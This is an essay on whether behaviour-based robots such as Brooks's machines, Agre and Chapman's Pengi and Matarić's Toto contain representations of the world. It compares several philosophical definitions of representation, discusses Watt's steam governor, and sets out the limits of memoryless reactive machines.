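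The evolutionary dates give less direct support than Brooks suggests for his claim that seeing and walking are harder than reasoning. About 84% of evolutionary time had passed before fish appeared, and much of it went into cells and photosynthesis rather than seeing and walking. Even counting only from the first fish, seeing and walking took about 200 times as long to evolve as reasoning. But elapsed time measures difficulty only if there was selection pressure towards reasoning throughout, and reasoning may have come late because earlier animals had little use for it. Brooks considers a different objection, that symbols were the breakthrough and researchers can start with them. He replies that mobile robots based on symbols have performed worse than robots without them.

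A traditional program might receive the facts `(CAN (SIT-ON PERSON CHAIR))` and `(CAN (STAND-ON PERSON CHAIR))`. Whoever wrote them had already picked the chair out of the scene and decided which of its properties mattered. Brooks thought this abstraction was most of the work, and that it left the program little to do except search. The right description also depends on the task. A program that has to reach some bananas needs to know about boxes and heights, while one that has to decide whether they are rotten needs different information.

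Brooks's own group also used abstraction. Someone set the distance at which each of Tom and Jerry's sensors fired, and that choice determined what counted as an obstacle. But a badly tuned sensor reveals the mistake by making the car hit the wall, while a poor description of a chair can go unnoticed for years in a program that never deals with a real one.

Brooks's remedy was to build complete creatures. He thought that nobody yet understood human intelligence well enough to divide it into the right parts, so researchers should begin with a simple whole and add to it, testing it in the real world at every step. Each part would produce activity and have its own connection to the world, instead of being a module that exchanges descriptions with other modules. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, accepted the aim of studying complete agents in real environments but denied that this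 required robots. He proposed using operating systems and databases as environments, partly because experiments there require less money and effort.

The remaining premise is that no part of such a creature serves as a model of the world. Brooks wrote that these robots have no variables to fill in, no rules to match and no choices to make, and that to a large extent the state of the world determines the action. For example, one of the laboratory's vision programs combined a routine that tracked a single blob in the image, and often lost it, with a noisy routine that detected motion. The program switched between them when either failed. The robot reliably chased a black bin on a string and a pink plastic flamingo. An onlooker would say that it was following an object, but the program did not represent identifiable objects.

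Brooks held that representations appear only in the eye or mind of the observer. William Rapaport's teaching notes, *Brooks: Intelligence without Representation*, equate this with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.

### A conclusion and a hypothesis

Brooks distinguished between a conclusion and a hypothesis that he drew from these premises. He concluded that, at the level of simple intelligence, explicit models of the world get in the way, and a robot does better to use the world as its own model by sensing it often enough. He hypothesized that representation is the "wrong unit of abstraction" for building the bulkiest parts of any intelligent system.

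Genghis walked over rough ground and Herbert fetched cans without a central model, so neither task requires one. This does not show that a model gets in the way. Showing that would require two robots with the same body and task, one with a model and one without. Brooks mostly compared his robots with Shakey and its successors, which had older computers and did different things. Shakey, for example, could take a new instruction to move a particular box to a particular room, while Herbert had no way of receiving such an instruction.

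The robots give the hypothesis only weak support. It depends on the evolutionary premise that perception and movement make up most of intelligence, and on layering continuing to work as systems grow. In 1990 Brooks listed getting more than about a dozen behaviour modules to cooperate as an unsolved problem. He also admitted that both camps had only "vague hopes" of generalising, since symbolic AI had sophisticated reasoning in impoverished domains and his own approach had simple tasks in messy ones. He called the two approaches somewhat complementary and left open whether to combine them. A year later, in *Intelligence Without Reason*, he was less favourable to robots that put symbolic reasoning on top of a reactive system. He thought they performed slightly better but only postponed the limitations of the reasoning part.

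Many readers took the title of Brooks's 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation* literally. Brooks calls criticism based on that reading invalid in a passage of *Intelligence Without Reason*, reprinted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020). He says he had rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit representations of goals within the machine, but that a robot can have "representations which are partial models of the world". By a traditional scheme he meant a central store that keeps knowledge independently of how the system acquired it, and an objective model that tracks each thing in the world with its own symbol.

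The clarification fits what he had already published. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* says that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world, and it calls Allen's repulsive forces an "internal representation". But the clarification makes his position less distinctive, since few people would defend a complete model of everything. The dispute becomes about how much a robot should store and in what form.

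In his later remarks in the same historical article, which date from 1997 to 2017, Brooks neither retracted the clarification nor added to it. In 1997 he recalled thinking that an insect navigating with a hundred thousand neurons could not be doing complex symbolic mathematics. He complained in 2012 that researchers were in a cul-de-sac because they modelled brains and computers on each other, and in 2017 of a bandwagon in machine learning. His targets had changed, but he was still objecting to borrowed ideas about how intelligence must work.

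### Pengi and the bee it is attacking

Agre and Chapman also did without a central model, but they kept a theory of representation. *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre, 1988) explains this theory through Pengi, the program that Agre and Chapman built to play the video game Pengo. The player controls a penguin on a board of ice cubes and bees. The penguin and the bees can kill each other by kicking ice cubes, and the bees can also kill the penguin by stinging it.

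Pengi represents objects with terms such as *the-bee-I-am-attacking* and *the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking*. A conventional program would instead give every object a name, such as BEE-34 or ICE-CUBE-61, and track its location. Pengi's terms are indexical because they pick out a thing by its relation to the agent, and functional because they pick it out by its role in what the agent is doing. Agre calls this deictic representation. If Pengi turns from one bee to another, *the-bee-I-am-attacking* applies to the second bee, and the same circuitry handles it.

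Pengi's best trick involves two ice cubes and a bee. On a board with 20 cubes and 3 bees, a program that named every object would have 20 × 19 × 3 = 1,140 ways of assigning objects to the three roles. Pengi needs only one circuit for the trick, with one term for each role.

Markers connect the terms to the screen. Pengi's visual system has six, and a marker placed on a moving object moves with it. By convention, marker 0 stays on the penguin and marker 1 on the current bee, while marker 2 keeps jumping to other moving things. If marker 2 lands on a bee that is more dangerous or easier to attack, marker 1 moves there, and Pengi stops whatever it was doing about the old bee. About twenty visual operations determine such things as whether two marked objects line up or whether the space between them is clear.

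The rest of Pengi, which Agre calls the central system, consists of several hundred gates and has no registers. Delay lines keep the results of each visual operation available for one extra tick, so the circuit can use results from the previous tick. The only other state Pengi keeps from one tick to the next is in the visual system, mainly the positions of the markers.

The trick works as follows when a bee is not in line with any ice cube:

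1. The visual system checks that a nearby cube, if kicked, would slide along a clear channel and stop against a second cube, in line with the bee.
2. The penguin kicks the first cube, which slides until it hits the second.
3. The circuit now receives signals that a cube is lined up with the bee and the way is clear. The penguin moves behind the cube and kicks it at the bee.

Pengi makes the second kick because of where things are on the board, whereas a planner would make it because it was the next step of the plan. Pengi would make the same kick if a bee had happened to kick the cube into position, and it won't make the kick if the bee has flown off in the meantime. Other routines work the same way. *Situated Activity*, a set of teaching notes, gives two rules: run away when something is chasing you, and kick through a wall when you run into it. A player who follows both will run, kick and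 run again, though repetition isn't part of either rule.

Critics asked whether the markers were just variables under another name. Agre answered that a variable links two abstractions inside a machine, whereas a marker links the agent to a thing in the world. He also rejected the suggestion that the image on Pengi's retina was a world model, arguing that an image records only light intensities, not which objects there are or how they are related. Both replies fit the design he intended better than the actual program. Pengi never processed an image. Its visual system looked up the answers in the game's data, where every bee and cube already had an identity and a position. Agre acknowledged that this left important issues unaddressed. Pengi is therefore evidence that an agent with excellent vision needs little machinery to decide what to do, but it does not meet Brooks's demand for testing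 with real sensors.

Visual operations were the bottleneck in Pengi, even though vision itself was taken care of. Pengi often had three uses for the same operation on one tick, and arranging which use took priority was the hardest part of building the circuit. Much as in subsumption, the designers could declare that one action overrode another. Where this was not enough, they installed a second copy of the operation.

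Pengi played slightly better than Agre and won from time to time. Agre did not offer it as a general design. The whole board is always in view in the game, and he expected other activities to need internal state. When asked what Pengi would do about one especially dangerous bee, he answered that people can't keep track of one monster among identical ones either, and that in ordinary life they mark a thing or put it in a special place. He allowed that proper names are sometimes useful for referring to people, who differ from one another in ways that matter. He considered names part of natural language, which an agent would use in addition to deictic terms.

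### Toto's map

Brooks conceded that his architecture seemed unable to support maps, since it has no data structures and no easy way to store anything centrally beyond simple numbers. Maja Matarić, a member of his laboratory, nevertheless built a map in a robot called Toto.

The robot Toto had twelve sonar sensors arranged in a circle and a compass. Its lower layers made it wander without collisions and follow walls and corridors. Further behaviours recognised types of landmark, such as a wall, a corridor or an area of clutter. The layer above contained a stock of identical behaviours. When Toto came to a new landmark, an unused behaviour from this stock became the landmark's "place" and switched on links to the behaviours for neighbouring landmarks. The linked behaviours formed a graph whose nodes were small groups of finite-state machines. A node grew more active when the robot seemed to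 be at the landmark it represented.

To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed a button on the robot, and activation spread from the goal's node along the links. For example, if five landmarks, A to E, form a loop, with Toto at A and the goal at D, activation passes from D to C and E, then from C to B and from E to A. If Toto always heads for the neighbour whose signal arrives first, it goes to E and then on to D. No node holds the route A, E, D. If someone carried Toto to B on the way, it would not have to plan again, because the signal from C would already be reaching B when the nodes registered the new position.

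Matarić improved Toto's map in stages. She first added expectations based on which landmarks had come before, which let the robot work out where it was after getting lost. She then added a rough estimate of position, calculated from the compass heading over time, which helped the robot tell similar landmarks apart. Brooks stresses that each improvement only required new behaviours in the existing network. Each also gave the robot more stored information about things its sensors could not detect.

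This makes Toto the hardest case for Brooks among his own laboratory's robots. He says outright that Toto has a map and a sense of where it is on the map, and he calls the map's elements representations. The nodes keep their information about a corridor long after Toto has left it. Whether they count as representations in a stricter sense depends on the definition, but they make it hard to maintain the premise that no part of the creature serves as a model of the world. Toto still fits the narrower claim in his clarification, because its map is partial and no routine can read or change it as a whole, whereas Shakey's routines could do so with its list of statements. The node for the goal stays active until the robot arrives, which is also hard to reconcile with his rejection of explicit goals.

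### Trial against derivation

Brooks thought that his robots were easy to debug because one can watch a robot and see at a glance how it interacts with the world. He acknowledged that more global behaviour has to emerge from the interaction of smaller units, with no guarantee in advance that it will, so the builder relies on "expectations without hard proofs". In 1990 he saw no prospect of a useful theory in the near term, because nobody knew how to formalise the interaction between a robot and its environment. The 2020 historical article quotes a description of the laboratory's robots as "patch upon patch upon kludge".

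Rosenschein's derivation covers every history that the designer's assumptions allow, including ones that no test has produced, but it guarantees nothing if an assumption is false. A trial covers only what happened during it, but its result also depends on facts about the floor, the lighting and the sensors that nobody thought to write down. In the case of Herbert's arm, a designer following Rosenschein would have had to state that the wheels stop only in front of a can, and would probably have noticed that this was untrue. Brooks's group didn't need the statement, because the arm coped with the exceptions, but it would be hard to predict which other buildings the arrangement would work in.

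Kaelbling and Rosenschein objected to Brooks's layering because of the work it makes for the designer. They thought it encouraged "linear thinking" and led to narrow behaviours that do not recombine. They preferred to have some modules extract broadly useful information from several sources and others use it for several purposes. With five kinds of information and four activities, their approach needs nine modules. If every activity needs every kind of information and does its own sensing, the designer has to build twenty connections.

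Brooks rejected the comparison's assumption that one form of the information suits all four activities. He thought that the right description depends on the task and that the pursuit of general-purpose perception had misdirected vision research. Herbert's grasp supports him, because an infrared beam between the fingers is a better trigger for closing the hand than any general description of the desk would be. But Toto's landmark detectors supply the same information to every node, both for building the map and for using it, which supports Kaelbling and Rosenschein. The two sides also differed less on hardware than on method. Kaelbling and Rosenschein regarded their division between perception and action as conceptual, and left open whether the finished machine should have separate modules for each. Brooks listed among his unsolved problems how to combine several sources of perceptual information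 when a task requires it, and how to automate building interfaces between behaviours.

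## What counts as a representation, tested on these machines

In 1991 Brooks wrote that nothing in his robots served as a model of the world. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, answered that the same robots had "substantial internal representations". Neither side disputed how the circuits worked, so their disagreement is largely about the word "representation". Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), compares it to "game", a word for many things that share no single defining feature. People apply "representation" to beliefs, maps, tree rings and traffic signals.

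Five meanings of "representation" matter for the robots of the 1980s, and four machines help to distinguish them. Braitenberg's vehicle with crossed wires steers towards a lamp. The ring robot's register counts cells, and in this section the robot also drops a parcel whenever the register holds 2, because cell 2 has a chute. Pengi keeps visual markers on bees and ice cubes, and Toto stores a network of landmarks.

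### Symbols in a language

In the strictest sense, a representation is a symbol in a language that has a grammar for combining symbols. The meaning of a combination depends on its parts and their arrangement, and the machine has rules that operate on combinations according to their form. Shakey's formula `inroom(o1, r2)` qualifies because replacing `r2` with `r3` gives a new statement with a predictable meaning, and the planner can apply the same rules to both.

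None of the four machines has symbols of this kind. The vehicle has only two signals that vary continuously with the light. The register is a slightly harder case, because in binary notation the meaning of "10" depends on the order of the digits. But the circuit could use any other assignment of bit patterns to the four counts, so this grammar belongs to how the designer reads the register. Pengi's term *the-bee-I-am-attacking* has a grammar in English, but no part of the program can replace "bee" with "ice cube".

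The arrangement of parts in Toto's network matters, since a link between two nodes corresponds to a route between two landmarks, so the network is more like a map than a sentence. The philosopher Charles Peirce, whose classification Ramsey adopts, called such representations icons because their structure resembles what they represent. He contrasted them with indices, such as tree rings, which have a causal or lawlike connection to what they represent, and with symbols, such as words, which depend on convention.

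Markman and Dietrich (2000), in *Extending the classical view of representation*, require less of a symbol. It need only be discrete and have an arbitrary relation to what it represents. The register's values meet both conditions.

### States that correlate with something

Rosenschein's definition of information content makes the notion of representation much wider. A state represents whatever must be true when it occurs, given the background constraints. All four machines have such states. In the vehicle, a stronger signal on the left carries the information that more light is reaching the left sensor. It also carries the information that a lamp is on the left, but only if the surroundings contain no mirrors or second lamps. Toto's nodes depend on a similar assumption, that no two landmarks produce similar sonar and compass readings.

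If strict correlation with a fact is enough for representation, a stone warmed by the sun has representations too, and no representation can be wrong. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, distinguishes information, which is always true, from representation, which may be false. Ramsey thinks the possibility of error is essential. One of the main reasons for attributing representations to a system is to explain some of its failures by a false representation, which is impossible if representations cannot be false.

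### States that another part uses

Ruth Millikan's theory in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) allows for error by adding a consumer. One part of a system produces a state, and another part, the consumer, uses it to do a job. The state represents the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the normal way, which is the way evolution or design selected it for. If the state occurs without that condition, it is false.

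In the ring robot, the consumer is the mechanism that releases the parcel. Its job is to put parcels in the chute, and it succeeds in the normal way only if the robot is at cell 2 when the register holds 2. The value 2 therefore represents "the robot is at cell 2". After a slip, that representation is false and the parcel lands on the floor. This improves on Rosenschein's definition because the content stays the same when slips become possible, and because there is a reason to say that the register represents position instead of the number of ticks since the start.

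A state can meet this condition without looking like a representation. Markman and Dietrich describe a robot, built by Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier, that tells large cylinders from small ones by driving round them. Its outer wheel has to turn faster than its inner one, especially on a tight circle. If the wheels are 10 cm apart, the ratio of their speeds is 25 to 15, or about 1.67, on a circle of radius 20 cm, and 55 to 45, or about 1.22, on a circle of radius 50 cm. The part of the robot that sorts cylinders uses this ratio as a stand-in for size, and a skidding wheel could make the ratio indicate the wrong size.

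Pengi and Toto also pass. Pengi's circuit aims its kicks by marker 1, whose function is to stay on the current bee. If the marker were on an ice cube, the penguin would attack the wrong thing. Pengi's simulated vision makes such mistakes unlikely, but the theory requires only that they be possible. Toto can mistake one corridor for another. The wrong node then becomes active, and the robot may set off in the wrong direction.

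The vehicle is the contested case. Suppose an engineer builds it to find charging lamps. Its motors then have a function, which they perform in the normal way only if the stronger signal comes from the side where the lamp is, and a mirror can make them steer the wrong way. Strictly applied, the theory implies that the two signals represent where the lamp is. Braitenberg's own vehicle has no function, so if it drives into a mirror, nothing has gone wrong and no signal was false. The theory can therefore attribute representations to one vehicle and not to an identical one, depending on why each was built.

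This has led critics to doubt the theory. Müller asks whether anything has a function in itself. The bimetallic strip in a thermostat measures temperature because someone put it there to do so, and it would apparently lose that function if people used it for something else. Ramsey complains that Millikan leaves it unclear what it means for part of a machine to consume a representation. He notes that she seems to count even the flow of adrenaline in a threatening situation as something close to a representation, though he allows that her account can be read more favourably.

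Work on trained neural networks has made the requirement of use more precise. Researchers can often train a second program to read some fact off a network's internal state, but that establishes only a correlation. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025), Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose that a belief-like state in a language model should also be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model. One can test for use by changing the state and observing whether behavior changes. If an experimenter forces the ring register to 2 at cell 1, the parcel drops at cell 1. An indicator light wired to the register correlates with position just as well, but switching it on by hand does not make the parcel drop.

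### Stand-ins for what is absent

A wire that carries a signal from a sensor to a motor affects the motor only while the signal lasts. In *Representational Genera* (1991), John Haugeland reserved the word "representation" for systems that have to coordinate their behaviour with things that are not always present to them. Something inside such a system stands in for the missing things and guides behaviour in their place, and this stand-in belongs to a general scheme that allows for many related ones.

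Andy Clark and Rick Grush developed a similar view in *Towards a Cognitive Robotics* (1999). Their example is a fast arm movement, where signals from the limb may arrive too late to guide it. A circuit that receives a copy of the command sent to the muscles can predict those signals and supply the prediction in their place. The circuit could also run while the arm stays still, as when a person imagines the movement.

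The vehicle clearly fails the test, since its signals vanish with the light, but Toto clearly passes. While Toto is still at landmark A, activation can spread through nodes for places its sensors cannot detect, and this determines which way the robot sets off.

The ring register is a borderline case. Its sensor reads 0 at cells 1, 2 and 3, so only the count distinguishes the cell with the chute from its neighbours. The count's four values form a small scheme, as Haugeland requires. The register resembles Clark and Grush's predicting circuit because it advances whenever the wheels should advance, whether or not they do. But the robot cannot run the count ahead to find where two more steps would take it. The register counts as a representation if "absent" means undetected, but not if a representation must also work while the machine is disengaged from the world.

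Pengi always has the whole board in view, so its markers do not stand in for absent bees or cubes. But the board does not show which of several identical bees Pengi is attacking, and marker 1 preserves this from one tick to the next. Vera and Simon point out that nothing physically attaches the markers to objects in the world, and that even if a paint sprayer did mark the objects, the program would have to find and interpret the paint every time.

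Markman and Dietrich treat some lasting states as part of the classical view of representation, but they think it has assumed too many of them. In experiments on "change blindness", people often miss changes to parts of a picture they were not attending to. This suggests that people keep little of a scene once they look away, which does them little harm because most of the scene will still be there when they look back. Pengi keeps as little of its scene as its game allows.

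### Descriptions chosen because they explain

The remaining notion, Dennett's intentional stance, starts from the person giving the explanation and is worth adopting when it helps to predict behaviour. Ramsey's example of a rock that "believes" it should sit very still shows how easily one can adopt the stance. The description fits the rock but doesn't improve anyone's predictions. Ramsey adds that Dennett would consider it misguided to look for one concrete state inside the system that does the representing.

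Frances Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* (2020) allows for such states but takes a deflationary view of their content. A computational theory describes a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes. The theorist then adds what Egan calls a gloss, an interpretation in everyday terms that connects the mechanism with whatever the theorist wants to explain. The ring circuit counts in a cycle of four and sometimes resets. Someone who wants to know why the parcels land in the chute will gloss its values as cells, while someone testing the clock may gloss the same circuit's values as ticks.

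On these views, representation is a matter of degree. An observer who says that the vehicle wants to reach the lamp can predict that it will turn, but could predict this just as easily from the wiring, and could also work out from the wiring what happens if someone covers a sensor. Saying that the ring robot keeps track of where it is saves the observer a little work. The saving is large with Pengi, because "it is attacking that bee" summarises several hundred gates, and with Toto, because "it is going to D" is enough to predict what the robot will do wherever someone puts it down.

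### Ramsey's job description test

Ramsey's job description challenge is a test for any theory that mentions inner representations. A theorist who calls a state a representation has to describe something the state does that is recognisably representing, and explain how its content bears on what it does. Similarly, a biologist can call a structure a pump only if it moves material from one place to another. If it only absorbs a chemical, it is acting as a sponge.

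Explaining where a representation's content comes from is different from explaining what makes it a representation. A compass needle designates north because it varies reliably with magnetic north. Someone could understand this perfectly without knowing that people use compasses to find out which way they are facing, and that use is what makes a compass serve as a representation. Ramsey also sets aside as trivial the questions of whether a physical system can be described in terms of representations, which is always possible, and whether it must be, which is never strictly necessary. The description matters only if it explains something that "causal link" would not.

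The vehicle fails the test. Its right wheel speeds up because more light is falling on the left sensor. This explanation gives the same predictions as saying that the left signal represents a lamp on the left, and it also covers light reflected from a mirror. Ramsey calls a state like the left signal a mere causal relay. He argues that if relays counted as representations, a purely mechanical theory of the mind would become almost impossible to state, since any mechanism has inner states that respond to inputs.

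The competing description of the register is that it works like the timer in an old washing machine, which steps through a fixed cycle and opens valves at certain points. That explains why the parcel drops on every fourth tick, but not why it lands in the chute. It lands there because the register's values follow one another in the same order as the cells, and the same correspondence explains why a slip puts the parcel on the floor. Ramsey argues that icons such as maps and models can function as representations inside a mechanism, while indices cannot. The register only just qualifies, because the reset at cell 0 makes it partly an index and the counting makes it partly a map with four places.

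Pengi's markers are less like a map than Toto's links are. A marker mainly keeps successive visual operations on the same bee and does not describe that bee, so calling it "a link that the circuit can move" explains almost as much as calling it "a representation of the current bee". Toto's links easily count as a representation, because they match the routes between landmarks and the robot uses the same links for whatever destination a person chooses. We cannot explain why Toto takes a good route to a newly chosen destination without mentioning that match.

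| Notion | Vehicle | Ring register | Pengi's markers | Toto's nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol in a language | no | no | no | no |
| Correlation | yes | yes, as far as slips allow | yes | yes |
| Used stand-in that can be wrong | only if someone built it for a purpose | yes, with the parcel mechanism | yes | yes |
| Stand-in for something absent | no | yes, if "undetected" is enough | only for which bee it is attacking | yes |
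| Useful description | barely | somewhat | very | very |
| Ramsey's test | fails | narrowly passes | doubtful | passes |

Ramsey admits that his test requires judgement, and another reader might place the register or the markers a step higher or lower. He concludes that classical theories, with their symbols and models, mostly pass and that newer theories mostly fail. Toto is an exception. It came from the laboratory most hostile to classical models, but it passes because it contains a map.

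### Are Pengi and Brooks's robots symbol systems?

Vera and Simon's definition of "symbol" is broader than language but narrower than mere correlation. They define symbols as patterns that can denote something, such as an object, a sensation or a movement. A system must also be able to compare these patterns and behave differently depending on whether two of them match. A physical symbol system has a memory for such patterns and processes that form them from sensory input, modify them, and turn some of them into action. The definition doesn't require a plan, a central model or words.

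Brooks's Allen fits this definition fairly well, since its lowest layer turns sonar readings into numbers and calculates a motor command from them. Vera and Simon conclude that such robots are "orthodox symbol systems". Braitenberg's vehicle does not fit, because it has no memory and compares nothing. Vera and Simon say that one need not think of wired-in connections of this kind as symbols, though relations of denotation are still present.

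Their argument about Pengi relies on a comparison with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One program solves it by storing a list of goals and never looking at the pegs, so it cannot recover if somebody moves a disk. Another program stores only its current goal. It looks for the largest disk that is not yet on the final peg, and if that disk cannot move there, it looks for the largest disk in the way and tries to move that one to the other peg.

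Three disks start on peg A and must end on peg C. Disk 3 cannot move because disk 2 is on top of it, and disk 2 cannot move because disk 1 is on top of it. The program therefore moves disk 1 to C and checks the pegs again. Repeating this solves the puzzle in seven moves. An interruption does no harm, because the program works out each move from the current positions of the disks.

This second program is as situated as Pengi, and Vera and Simon wrote it as ordinary symbolic rules. "The largest disk in the way" picks out different disks at different times, just as *the-bee-that-is-chasing-me* picks out different bees. They argue that if such terms are not symbols, then English phrases such as "that bee" and pronouns such as "she" are not symbols either. They also mention a program that models an expert player of the video game *Super Mario Bros. 3* and uses terms like "closest-enemy", although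 it runs on Soar, a standard example of a symbolic architecture.

The argument refutes the view that terms relative to the agent cannot be symbols. It does less to show that Pengi is built like the puzzle program, which has explicit rules that another process matches and applies. The broad definition also weakens the argument. Ramsey criticises a related definition by Allen Newell, Simon's long-time collaborator, in which X designates Y for a process if the process's behaviour, given X, depends on Y. How someone digests a cold beer depends on what they have already eaten, so by this definition the beer designates the earlier meal.

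Clancey (1993), replying to Vera and Simon, objected that "symbol system" now covered vending machines, expert systems, situated automata, cats and people, and so could not help anyone design a better robot. He distinguished first-person representations, which the agent itself perceives and interprets, as a hiker does a map, from third-person representations, which are correspondences that somebody else finds by looking inside the agent. Vera and Simon had cited DNA as a case of symbolic information without consciousness. Clancey replied that DNA is a code for the biologist who reads it, but the organism does not interpret it as meaning anything.

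On this view, Pengi and Brooks's robots have only third-person symbols. Clancey calls them stand-ins and borrows Bickhard's comparison with Morse code. They are not a language for the robot, because they have no vocabulary or syntax and no meaning beyond the correspondence. The one difference he sees between Pengi's stand-ins and those in most programs is that each of Pengi's covers a whole combination of perceiving and acting.

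Clancey's distinction is real, but it does not separate Pengi from Shakey. He says that MYCIN, an early medical expert system, manipulates its rules only according to their form, whereas the doctor who uses it has to work out what they mean for the patient. Shakey manipulates its formulas in the same way as MYCIN. By Clancey's standard, none of these machines has first-person representations, so the standard separates people from programs rather than one kind of program from another.

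In his own reply, *The Symbolic Worldview* (1993), Agre took Vera and Simon to be defending a general way of looking at minds more than a hypothesis that Pengi might refute. His positive view is clearer in his earlier notes. *Writing and Representation* (Agre, 1988) objects to the idea that a representation has content independently of any agent's identity, location or activities. Agre's model of a representation was a sheet of written instructions that someone is holding. "Turn left at the next corner" gives no route until a particular person, on a particular street, follows it. Vera and Simon could accept this example, since they allow symbols to depend on the situation, but they do not accept that it calls for a new theory.

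Müller thinks that Brooks's robots have exactly as much representation as traditional programs. A number in a register looks like a representation to programmers, while a setting of logic gates does not, but this makes no difference to the machine. He concludes that Brooks's approach is distinctive because it gave up central control. This explains well how Allen differs from Shakey, but it is less helpful for comparing Toto with the vehicle. Both lack central control, but they differ in whether anything inside them can stand in for an absent place.

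### The steam-engine governor

The most discussed machine in this debate is James Watt's governor, a device more than two hundred years old that keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), Tim van Gelder contrasted the governor with an imaginary device that measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. Watt's governor adjusts the valve without measuring, comparing or calculating, and van Gelder suggested that minds might be more like the governor than like a computer.

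The obvious reply is that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder answered that a mere correlation is not a representation, and that even the correlation fails while the speed is changing. For an arm of length l on a spindle turning at Ω radians per second, and with g as the acceleration due to gravity, the angle θ from the vertical settles where

cos θ = g / (lΩ²).

With arms 30 cm long, this gives an angle of about 48 degrees at 7 radians per second and 59 degrees at 8. If the speed jumps from 7 to 8, the arms are still at 48 degrees at first and take time to rise. Below about 5.7 radians per second they hang straight down, so the angle is the same at all slower speeds. Van Gelder also argued that the arms and the engine continuously affect each other, and that equations capture this relationship better than saying that one represents the other.

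William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998) that the angle does represent the speed, because the valve uses it. The linkage was designed to make the angle control the steam, which works only because the angle varies with the speed. Anyone explaining the device to a newcomer would point this out.

Under Millikan's notion, Bechtel is right, and the lag that van Gelder pointed to even supports Bechtel's view. When the angle is 48 degrees and the spindle is turning at 8 radians per second, the angle briefly misrepresents the speed, and the valve is too far open as a result. Under Haugeland's notion, van Gelder is right, because only during the lag can the arms stand in for a speed that is no longer acting on them. Van Gelder is also right under Ramsey's test, because the equations predict everything the governor does, including the lag, and calling the angle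 a representation adds only that the device has a purpose. The same is true of a vehicle that someone built to find charging lamps.

### Is the representation only in the observer?

A respectable argument supports Brooks's remark that representations appear only in the eye or mind of the observer. Ramsey quotes an early version from Dennett, in which something is a representation only for someone who uses it. Driftwood that happens to spell "uninhabited beach" represents nothing until someone reads it. If inner representations needed such a reader, the machine would have to contain a little person, whose head would contain further representations that needed their own reader, and so on without end.

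The ring robot shows how to stop the regress. The user of its register is a mechanism that releases parcels and has no beliefs or understanding, but whether its response to the value 2 succeeds depends on where the robot is. Dennett himself thought that one could avoid the regress by dividing the user's work among simpler and simpler parts.

How far Brooks was right depends on what counts as a representation. If a representation is a symbol in a language, his remark is true of all four machines, because the only sentences about bees, cells or landmarks are in people's heads and notes. It is false of Shakey, which had formulas in its memory. If a representation is a correlation, the remark is false, because the register would match the robot's position even with nobody in the building. People choose only which of the matching facts to mention.

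With used stand-ins, the remark confuses the observer with the designer. The designer has a say in what the register represents that an observer who only watches does not, since the parcel mechanism has a job only because somebody built it to do that job. Braitenberg's vehicle has no agreed job, so whether to speak of representation there is a choice of words that changes no prediction. The same is true of the governor, since van Gelder and Bechtel agree about every movement of its arms.

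If a representation is a useful description, then it trivially comes from an observer, but the observer cannot make it useful at will. Which node is active explains why "it is going to D" predicts what Toto will do and "it is going to C" does not.

The remark is hardest to defend for Toto. Suppose its landmarks form a loop from A to E. While the robot is at A, somebody deletes the link between D and E from its map and presses the button for D. Toto will take the longer route, through B and C, even if nobody is watching and the corridor from E to D is still open.

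## Tasks that a mechanism without an internal model cannot do

Toto needs its map because its best direction at landmark A depends on corridors that it cannot sense from there. Braitenberg's vehicles and Herbert worked with much less. There is an exact limit on what machines can do if they store nothing from one moment to the next, and the ring robot shows what that limit is.

### Two places with one reading

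Suppose that at every tick the ring robot either moves one cell clockwise or stops for good, and that its wheels never slip. It must start at cell 0 and stop at cell 2. As before, the sensor reads 1 only at cell 0. Without a register, the robot can only follow a fixed map from readings to actions, and there are four such maps.

| Action on reading 1 | Action on reading 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| stop | go or stop | stays at cell 0 |
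| go | stop | stops at cell 1 |
| go | go | circles for ever |

All four fail because the robot has to go at cell 1 and stop at cell 2, and both cells give the reading 0. More generally, no fixed map from readings to actions succeeds if a machine must pass through two situations that give the same reading and no single action is acceptable in both. Adding gates between the sensor and the wheels doesn't help, since the circuit receives the same input in both places. A sensor that distinguished the two cells would help, and so would an easier task. If the robot could stop at any cell except cell 0, the second map in the table would succeed.

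The argument assumes that the machine always responds to a reading in the same way. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, gives an example where choosing at random helps. To reach its goal, a machine has to take different actions in two states that look identical. A machine with a fixed response to each reading never reaches the goal, but one that keeps choosing at random eventually does with probability one, because a wrong choice only delays it. Random choice is less reliable on the ring, where a robot that stops at the wrong cell cannot start again. If the robot goes with probability p whenever the sensor reads 0, and always goes on a reading of 1, its chance of stopping at cell 2 is p / (1 + p + p²), which is always less than one third.

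### One bit or a spot of paint

One bit of internal state is enough for the task. The robot stores its previous reading and stops only when both the present and previous readings are 0. At cell 1 the previous reading was 1, so the robot continues. At cell 2 both readings are 0, so it stops.

The robot can also do without the bit if it can leave a mark. Suppose it has a nozzle that sprays paint on the floor of the next cell, and a second sensor that detects paint. If the first sensor reads 1, the robot sprays the next cell and goes. If the first sensor doesn't read 1 but the second detects paint, the robot goes without spraying. Otherwise it stops.

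| Cell | Reading | Previous reading | Paint | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | no | go (and spray cell 1) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | go |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | no | stop |

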